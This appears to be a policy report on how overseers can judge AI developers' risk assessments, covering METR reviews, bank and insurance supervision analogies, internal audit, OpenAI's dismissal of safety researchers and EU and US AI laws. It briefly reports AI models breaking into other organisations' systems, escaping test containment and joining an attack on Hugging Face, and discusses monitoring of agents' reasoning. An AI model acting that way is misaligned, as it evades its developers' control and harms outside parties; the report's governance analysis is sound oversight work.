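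The Frontier Risk Report covered 16 February to 16 March. At that time Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by Opus 4.6, so it could not have told METR about it. Even an assessor that chooses its own questions depends on how well the developer knows what has happened inside the company.

OpenAI has had several outside assessments, but in most of them METR tested a model or investigated an incident itself, rather than critiquing a long argument by OpenAI. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 used a list of assumptions similar to the one it later sent to Anthropic. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before OpenAI released it in November 2025. It also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and investigated the attack on Hugging Face after that model took part in it. Tests of a model's abilities might not have revealed the weakness in OpenAI's containment.

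These assessments provide useful evidence about OpenAI's models, but less about whether OpenAI reasons well when it judges catastrophic risk. The record for Google DeepMind is even thinner and consists mainly of Google's participation in the Frontier Risk Report. An overseer cannot use METR's criticisms of Anthropic to rank the three companies, because a developer that publishes only a two-page summary and invites no review will have no list of significant issues. Anthropic has published more of its reasoning, so reviewers have had more opportunities to find mistakes in it.

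### Who invites the reviewers

Developers usually decide whether a review takes place, which chapter it covers and what the reviewer can see. These choices affect the published record even if every reviewer is honest. A company is more likely to invite outsiders to examine work it believes will stand up to scrutiny, and it can postpone reviews of subjects where its evidence is weak.

Letting developers veto reviews can distort the record further. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, seven of them favourable, and developers block two of the three unfavourable ones. The public then sees seven favourable reviews out of eight, or 88%, when the true share is 70%. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has vetoed a METR review. But if a developer can block a review and the reviewer cannot disclose this, readers cannot know how many are missing.

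METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. It relies on donations. A developer could still make METR's work much harder by withdrawing access. In November, critics raised this dependence when they questioned how far METR can act as a check on Anthropic.

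METR's published criticisms are probably harsher than they would be if it cared mainly about keeping its access. It reported a counting error in Anthropic's survey and called the evidence in the February chapter inadequate. It also said that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold without declaring it, in the same month that the company planned to sell shares to the public. The agreement in all five verdicts is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the risks really were low, that METR and Anthropic overlook the same problems, or some of both.

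More reviewers with different backgrounds would help distinguish between these explanations. Mother Jones describes the people who work on catastrophic AI risk as a small world, and nearly all the published reviews of Anthropic's arguments come from one organisation in it. Engineers from other industries might share fewer of its assumptions, though they would need time to learn how AI developers work.

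Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect the terms of access to differ in future. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff much the same access to its premises and researchers as employees have. These evaluators should be able to ask about subjects that Anthropic did not choose to write up, but Mother Jones points out that their access still depends on company policy, unlike that of bank examiners.

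## How can an overseer judge whether management is competent to assess its risks?

An overseer who cannot check a developer's conclusion can still examine the people who reached it and how they work. The quality of both can greatly change the overseer's estimate of the risk. In the earlier example, the developer claimed a risk of 1 in a million, and a 1% chance that its argument was flawed raised the total to about 11 in a million. If a weaker team gets such arguments wrong 10% of the time, the same claim from that team implies a risk of about 101 in a million.

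### Regulating how firms plan

Regulators in several industries already judge firms partly by how they manage risk. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. A regulator can intervene at the acting stage by telling firms which equipment or procedures to use, or at the output stage by setting a required result, such as a limit on emissions. Under management-based regulation, it intervenes at the planning stage by requiring firms to identify their own hazards and plan how to control them, and it oversees how they do this.

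Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat plants to analyse their own hazards. A plant draws a flow chart of its production, lists what could go wrong at each stage and chooses the points where it can control the danger. At each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides what to do if a reading falls outside it. Inspectors don't approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, go through the plant's records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its plan looks good.

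According to Coglianese and Lazer, this approach works best when firms differ greatly and the regulator finds their results hard to monitor. It leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks, and firms may follow rules more willingly if they wrote them. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly what good management is, so the regulator has to get involved at several stages of a firm's work.

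In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum apply the theory to AI. They consider fixed rules unrealistic for the technology because, as the Society for Risk Analysis' *THE FUTURE OF AI REGULATION* (2025) explains, it is too varied. They compare management-based rules to a leash, which protects other people only while someone holds it firmly. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes nearly all Western AI regulation up to that point as management-based.

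The evidence from environmental policy is mixed. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear found that factories cut their toxic releases more in American states that required pollution-prevention plans, but that the effect lasted only about six years. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main protection. A regulator can measure toxic releases and contaminated meat, so it finds out fairly soon if a firm's planning is poor. An overseer of catastrophic AI risk gets no such feedback, so it has to judge the planning itself.

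### How supervisors rate banks and insurers

American bank examiners have graded management for decades. Under the CAMELS system, they score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also assign an overall grade, which gives special weight to management.

For the "M" (management) in a bank's CAMELS rating, examiners judge whether its directors and managers can identify, measure, monitor and control its risks. They look at whether internal reports are accurate and timely, how managers responded to earlier criticism from auditors and supervisors, and whether one person dominates the board. An overseer could ask an AI developer most of these questions with little change. The grades are confidential, so examiners can be blunt without starting a run on the bank, but outsiders cannot easily check their judgement.

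Insurance supervisors start from the insurer's own account of its risks. Under European rules that took effect in 2016, each insurer must produce an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). In it, the insurer assesses how much capital its business needs, whether it will continue to meet the legal minimum, and how far its risks differ from the assumptions in the standard formula for capital requirements. The insurer must also take the results into account in its strategic decisions, so a supervisor can compare the ORSA with what the insurer later did. If an insurer's ORSA lists flood losses as its greatest threat while the company rapidly expands its flood business, the supervisor has good reason to ask whether the people who decided to expand had read it.

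The ORSA does not set the insurer's capital requirement, so insurers have much less reason to understate their risks in it than the German banks studied by Behn and colleagues, which gave lower risk estimates when those estimates determined their capital. Supervisors can still demand extra capital if an insurer's risks differ greatly from the standard assumptions or its governance is poor. AI developers' incentives are more like the banks', because a "low" risk rating helps justify releasing a product.

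### Do the ratings predict failure?

Examiners' ratings contain useful information, but it goes out of date quickly. In a 1998 study, the economists Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared CAMEL ratings (the "S" came later) with a statistical model based on banks' financial reports. Once a rating was more than about six months old, the model was usually better at predicting whether the bank would survive. The study tested the overall rating, not the management grade alone. A grade for an AI developer's management might go out of date even faster, since major models come out every few months and whole teams move or close.

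Ratings also depend on who gives them. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare their judgements of the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a rating.

Silicon Valley Bank shows that overseers can reach the right judgement too late. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly noticing weak risk management. They lowered the rating in the summer of 2022, and the bank failed the following March. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The length of time those findings stayed open would have been a better warning than the rating.

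The insurance evidence seems to give more support for judging management, but it comes only from companies that got into trouble. In 2002 a group of European supervisors led by Paul Sharma studied 21 failures and near failures of insurers in detail and traced them to problems with managers or owners. Some managers lacked skill or integrity, and others had moved into business they did not understand. Because the supervisors did not study healthy companies, they could not say how many insurers with equally poor managers had survived. Bad management is also easier to see once a company has failed.

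About 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014, which is enough to test a rating system. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and none has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can test whether a rating of their management predicts one.

### Public ratings of AI developers

Two nonprofits have published grades for AI developers. One of them, SaferAI, based in France, rates developers' safety frameworks against established risk management in other industries. It grades how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. A study its researchers published in late 2025 scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%.

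The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, covers more subjects in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms, information sharing and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. A panel of outside experts set the grades, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control such AI.

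| Developer | SaferAI score, July 2025 | FLI grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D |

The two organisations disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, partly because SaferAI grades a document while FLI grades a wider range of conduct. They agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead. In July 2026, those two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The ratings may still be right, because the two companies may run more dangerous tests than their competitors or be more open about the results. But neither rating could have revealed a test environment with an open internet connection.

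An outsider can learn from public documents which risks a company says it assesses, who it says is responsible and what it promises to do, but not whether staff follow the procedures. The FLI questionnaire adds detail, but the companies' answers are self-assessments too. Both sets of grades cover documents from 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The grades are most useful for finding gaps. For example, if a company has published no procedure for raising safety concerns, an overseer can ask whether one exists.

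### Internal audit at an AI developer

A company can also have its own staff judge how well it manages risk. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes an arrangement common in banks and other listed companies. The people who make the product manage its risks from day to day. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge them. Internal auditors, who are separate from both groups, report directly to the board of directors on whether the arrangement works, so that senior managers cannot easily suppress bad news.

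Gomez and colleagues describe how this could work at an AI developer. The auditors list everything in the company they could examine, rank the items by risk and propose a plan, which the board approves. They can then audit the models, the technical systems around them or the company's decision-making. For classifiers that guard against biological weapons, they might check whether the classifiers recognise dangerous requests, whether they run on every route to the model, and who is allowed to switch them off. In 2025, Anthropic's classifiers could have passed the first check while not running on contractors' conversations.

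Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and cost most to produce. Findings about governance stay current longer, because companies change their committees less often than their models. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a permanent head of audit who hires outside specialists for particular jobs, since this gives the company more control over who sees its secrets. The auditors would still need logs, incident records and interviews with staff as well as written policies.

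An internal audit team could also receive complaints from employees who don't trust their managers. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it. He also points out that auditors slow other people down, that they can come under senior managers' influence, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. An overseer would therefore want to know who can dismiss the head of audit, whether managers have ever narrowed an audit's scope, and how long reported problems went unfixed.

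According to Gomez and colleagues, there was little evidence in December 2025 that anyone gave this kind of assurance about how AI developers are run as a whole. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, so a developer that listed its shares there would soon need some. The requirement does not mention catastrophic risk, and the auditors might spend all their time on revenue and payroll.

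### Forecasts, warnings and the power to stop a release

Management's track record is better evidence of its competence than how it is organised. Developers make many predictions that can be checked within months, such as which tests the next model will pass, how often its safeguards will fail, or how long the company will take to notice a planted fault. An overseer can collect these predictions in advance and score them. If a developer makes 20 independent predictions with 90% confidence in each, and that confidence is justified, it should get about two wrong and has only about a 1% chance of getting six or more wrong.

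Twenty such predictions can therefore expose an overconfident team long before any catastrophe, but only if they are specific. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, which no later event could prove wrong. If it had instead given a 70% chance of meeting the threshold by a stated date, an overseer could score that forecast along with the company's others. A good score would still not show that the team can estimate very rare events, because those give it no feedback.

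An overseer can also trace what happened to past warnings. It would sample monitors' alerts, internal reviews and employees' messages, including some that managers rejected, then find out who received each warning, how long they took to decide and what reasons they gave. Managers should reject some warnings, since many are mistaken. But if they rejected nearly all of them to stay on schedule, the warnings were probably not influencing decisions.

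One warning at OpenAI would belong in such a sample. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to the company on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the letter claims that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter also says that an earlier reply from OpenAI to Congress did not mention the warnings.

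If this account is right, employees had identified the weakness and their managers knew about it. OpenAI says that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests better monitoring could have helped, though an attack is much easier to catch when the designers already know about it. OpenAI paused work with its most capable models after the incidents, so warnings can change its decisions. An overseer would want to see whether warnings also change its decisions before there is public damage.

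An overseer can also ask who has the power to stop a release and whether they have ever used it. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that the company says can delay a launch. Below it is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Obsolete that the company had put all of its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The article, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, also reports that the head of the Preparedness team had left the role, less than a year after OpenAI reassigned his predecessor. Rotation can bring in fresh views, but a leader who expects to serve for a year may find it harder to refuse a launch that senior executives want.

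A committee that has never stopped a release may have had no reason to, or it may be unable to. An overseer could tell which by reading the minutes of the committee's closest decisions. The overseer would look for evidence that members saw unfavourable results, asked for more work and got it, and would check whether anyone outside the committee had overruled them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

How a company treats employees who disagree with it also affects what an overseer can learn. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

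The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and asked the three, among others, to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, who had worked on METR's investigation as a contractor. Some of them had sent him disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

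OpenAI says that the researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI claims that they broke the policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI described a significant breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' own account. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

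The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, but that it gave no examples and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

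Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Critics also point to April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputed (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the 2026 case believed the researchers, but he accepts that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

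The public evidence does not settle the dispute. A company might well search phones and be suspicious of vanished messages whether it was looking for a real leak or trying to get rid of critics. OpenAI could give its evidence and the researchers' replies to an independent lawyer, who could report on whether the reasons were genuine without revealing secrets.

Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire the three safety researchers, the firings will probably make it harder for an overseer to learn from employees. CNBC (2026) reports Balesni as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their phones for messages to outsiders. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports Wang's fear that employees will not dare to tell auditors what is really happening. These claims come from people with a grievance, but they are plausible,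 because employees who cannot tell which conversation broke the rules will probably talk to evaluators less. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers asked for clear rules about working with outside organisations, which would help even if their dismissal was justified.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside evaluation, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes one of the agreements, under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the conditions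 and limits of their work. They could use some of that time to interview employees without managers present and compare the answers with the official account.

### Skill without candour

Some of the worst failures in other industries involved highly skilled people. Boeing was skilled enough to discover how slowly a pilot might respond to MCAS, but it did not tell the regulator. An overseer therefore needs to judge honesty separately from skill. Suppose a developer's staff would notice 90% of serious problems and the company would disclose 60% of those. The overseer would then hear about 54%. If the staff noticed every problem, that would rise only to 60%, but if the company instead disclosed 90% of what they found, it would rise to 81%.

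Disclosure is hard to measure because an overseer does not normally know what a company has withheld. The overseer can compare the company's earlier statements with facts that later came out from other sources, and can give credit for damaging information the company published without being asked. In 2026, Anthropic had to retreat from its first explanation of the break-ins, but it also volunteered alarming facts in its August report.

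Skill with familiar risks may not extend to new ones. OpenAI could build difficult tests of hacking ability, but it misjudged whether its own systems could contain the models taking them. An overseer could test how well a developer's risk team handles new risks by giving it an unfamiliar threat and a few days to analyse it. Specialists in that threat could then judge whether the team found the important steps, recognised what it did not know and asked the right people for help. One exercise would not prove that the team can handle every new danger, but it would reveal a weakness if the team forced the threat into an existing category.

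Ratings can also reward paperwork. A developer could raise its SaferAI score by publishing better procedures without changing how anyone works, and a small company with careful staff but few written policies would score badly. The Nimrod's safety case was well documented, but its independent adviser still missed the unassessed fire hazard. To guard against this, an overseer could give full credit for a procedure only if the developer provides a dated example of it changing a decision. New procedures would have no such examples, so the overseer would have to record them as untested, even if they were better than the old ones.

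## What do laws and voluntary agreements leave to the developer's judgement?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, and the newer agreements that place evaluators inside companies, are voluntary for developers, but a law can make outside scrutiny compulsory. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most severe risks from advanced AI. Most of these laws require developers to assess their own risks and publish how they do so, but the laws differ in how much of that assessment an outsider may question.

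### The rules and their status in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

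California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it includes incident reporting and whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit under it until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of one template. The main addition in Illinois is a yearly outside audit, which has no counterpart in the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

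On 9 September 2026, California added two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described a draft Great American AI Act that would rely on licensed verifiers. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord signalled there would be no government regulation for now.

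So in December 2026, only the European rules and SB 53 already impose safety duties on developers.

| Instrument | Who names the risks | Who assesses them | What an overseer may test | What follows from a bad assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Act defines systemic risk broadly | The developer | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
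| EU Code of Practice | The Code names four risks, and the developer must look for others | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Evaluators test the model; the Commission reads the framework and the report on each model | Enforcement under the Act |
| California SB 53 | The law defines catastrophic risk; the developer sets thresholds | The developer | No right to test; the state receives summaries | Up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or misleading people, but nothing for an honest mistake |
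| New York RAISE Act | As in California | The developer | No audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, on similar grounds |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The developer | A yearly auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs to check compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, on similar grounds |
| California SB 813 | Potentially a designated verifier | The verifier, if a developer hires one | Whatever the two agree | No direct penalty; a court can take the audit into account |
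| California AB 1405 | Nobody: the law regulates auditors | Not covered | Controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law | The auditor can lose its registration for breaking the rules |
| White House Accord | The companies | The companies, with an outside auditor or evaluator | Whatever the companies allow | No legal penalty |

### Named risks and the duty to look for others

The state laws define catastrophic risk by a minimum scale of harm and three ways a model could contribute to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,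 radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

This wording leaves out some large harms. If a model helped 300 separate gangs steal $5 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. The cyber-attack route covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal group directs the model at every stage. The list also omits manipulation of public opinion.

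The EU's Code requires every developer that signs it to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer must also look for other risks, starting from broad types of harm, such as harm to public health, public security or fundamental rights, and listing the risks of each type that its model could pose. It then decides which risks on the list are systemic, taking into account what it knows about its own model and similar ones. For each systemic risk, it also writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. None of the American laws contains a duty like this.

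The Code may already have affected what developers assess. The four risks it names are the same four as in OpenAI's second policy, which is where OpenAI covers manipulation. A law can therefore lengthen a developer's list of risks, but it cannot easily make the developer take the added risks as seriously as the ones it chose itself. A company that keeps two lists can use one to comply with the law and the other to make its most important decisions.

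A duty to search is also harder to enforce than a duty to assess a named risk. An official can see within minutes that a signatory's report has no section on cyber-attacks. But if the signatory searched for other risks and found none, the official has to judge whether it searched properly, which is nearly as hard as repeating the search.

### When European rules require outside evaluators

As NPR reports, the AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. Developers that sign the Code, however, must let qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves.

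The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the process, which roughly means that the new model has no greater capabilities and no new routes to harm. The second is when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

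Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating every test for a slightly smaller version of an existing model would be wasteful, and few organisations are qualified to do the work. But the developer initially decides whether an exception applies. The judgement that a new model is no more dangerous than the last is itself a risk assessment, which outside evaluators could usefully check.

The Code also covers assurance of the developer's risk management as a whole. As Gomez and colleagues explain, it makes the board or an equivalent body responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and it requires the company to decide who will assess whether its risk management processes are adequate and report to that body. The company may choose its internal auditors, an outside firm or both. The Code imposes no direct duty on any outside auditor.

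### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, a power that no American overseer in the table has. It can use this power when the documents it requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complied, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through the model's normal interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

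The Commission can choose its own tests. For example, if its experts thought a developer's laboratory questions measured the wrong skill, they could run a different test. If they found a serious risk, the Commission could require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

How useful this power is depends on how often the Commission uses it and how skilled its appointees are. The power also applies most clearly to models on the European market. The Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used only inside the company may not be covered either. That could exclude models such as Anthropic's Model 2 and the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

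American state laws are stronger on this point. In Illinois, a developer must explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state a summary of those assessments every three months, as California already requires. But the developer can propose another "reasonable schedule", and the state receives only a summary of the developer's own conclusions.

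### What an Illinois auditor will see

From 2028, Illinois will require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to show its auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor must be competent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

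The audit report must describe how far the developer complied with the rules, any important departures from them and the reasons for those departures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Illinois officials will also normally see the redacted version. The developer may remove trade secrets and material whose disclosure could harm security, provided it describes what kind of material it removed and why. California has the same rule for documents under SB 53 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), and both states require the developer to keep the unredacted text for five years. The audit provisions give officials no right to read that text, even if they suspect that a redaction hides something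 important.

Outside Illinois, American evaluators have to negotiate their access. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its release but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. The Illinois audit will not solve SecureBio's problem, because it covers the company's compliance and gives nobody a right to test a new model before release.

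### Honest mistakes

A developer that sincerely and reasonably but wrongly believes its model is safe has probably broken none of the three state laws. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It can also penalise a developer for not following its own framework. If the developer followed the framework but the framework was inadequate, neither rule applies.

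Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to make a dangerous model safer without having to show that the developer lied or broke a promise.

The penalties also differ greatly in size. A company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the Act. In Illinois, a company with $20 billion in revenue faces at most $3 million for a single repeat violation, a little over an hour's revenue. A developer that skipped its audit would face at most $1 million the first time, possibly less than the audit would have cost. It would still have to explain to customers and investors why it broke the law, which may deter a well-known company more than the fine.

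The state laws also rely on developers to report incidents, but they define incidents narrowly. In Illinois, a "critical safety incident" means a theft of model weights or a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited known damage, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. A regulator might therefore not hear about the near misses that are most useful for checking a developer's estimates.

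### Auditing a developer against its own framework

The most important choice in designing an audit is which standard the auditor applies. In a compliance audit like Illinois's, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the auditor applies an outside standard instead, someone other than the developer has decided at least part of what the developer should have done.

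Suppose two developers use the same test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards if a model scores 60%, and Developer B's if it scores 85%. Each builds a model that scores 70%. Only Developer A adds the safeguards, but both pass a compliance audit. If an outside standard required safeguards at 65%, Developer B would fail. If neither framework mentions manipulation, a compliance audit would not cover it, but an auditor applying the Code's list would expect both developers to have assessed it.

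Changes to a framework cause the same difficulty. Under the Illinois law, a developer that makes a material change, such as Anthropic's rewording of its weapons threshold in 2026, has to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The next auditor would normally measure the developer against the new threshold. The public could criticise the reasons, but the auditor would not have to decide whether they were good.

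| Instrument | What the developer is measured against | Could a review catch a missing risk? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An outside standard, applied by the Commission | Yes, if the Commission investigates |
| EU Code of Practice | An outside list and process, but the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Yes for the four named risks, less reliably for others |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer's own framework, without an audit | Only if it falls within the legal definition and an official notices |
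| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's own framework, with an audit | Only if it falls within the legal definition or made a public statement misleading |
| SB 813 | An outside standard, but voluntary and not yet written | Possibly |
| AB 1405 | State law and the company's internal protocols | No |
| White House Accord | The companies' own safety practices | Only if the auditor chooses to look |

The Code requires signatories to assess certain risks, including cyber-attacks, but leaves them to define the levels at which those risks become unacceptable. They have to justify those levels to the Commission, but no one has set a common figure. A signatory can therefore set a high bar for treating its model's hacking ability as unacceptable.

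The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that test regardless of the developer's own framework. The amendments that brought the act into line with SB 53 removed the ban.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. This is an advance because an outside auditor will check the developer's factual claims every year. An auditor could have found the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, provided Anthropic had promised in its framework to cover contractors. But the auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept its promises.

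An ambitious auditor might go further under the existing text. The audit has to cover the Act's whole section on frameworks, which includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who knew that a developer had ignored a serious threat could conclude that its public claim of "low" risk was misleading. The Act's section on equivalent federal rules also refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which sounds broader than compliance. Nobody will know how auditors and courts read these passages until 2028 at the earliest. A cautious auditor whose client can replace it the next year has little reason to choose the wider reading.

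### California's plan for verifiers

SB 813 could eventually produce audits that assess whether a model is dangerous without starting from the developer's thresholds. By January 2028, a state agency has to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must be expert in assessing the risks of AI models and in choosing how to measure them. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

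However, no developer has to hire one. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law contains neither the commission nor the standards.

A developer might still hire a verifier to get evidence it can use in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit under one of the agency's identified standards is relevant to the case but not conclusive. A favourable audit would help the developer's defence, but an unfavourable one could help the other side, so developers will be most willing to hire verifiers when they expect a good result.

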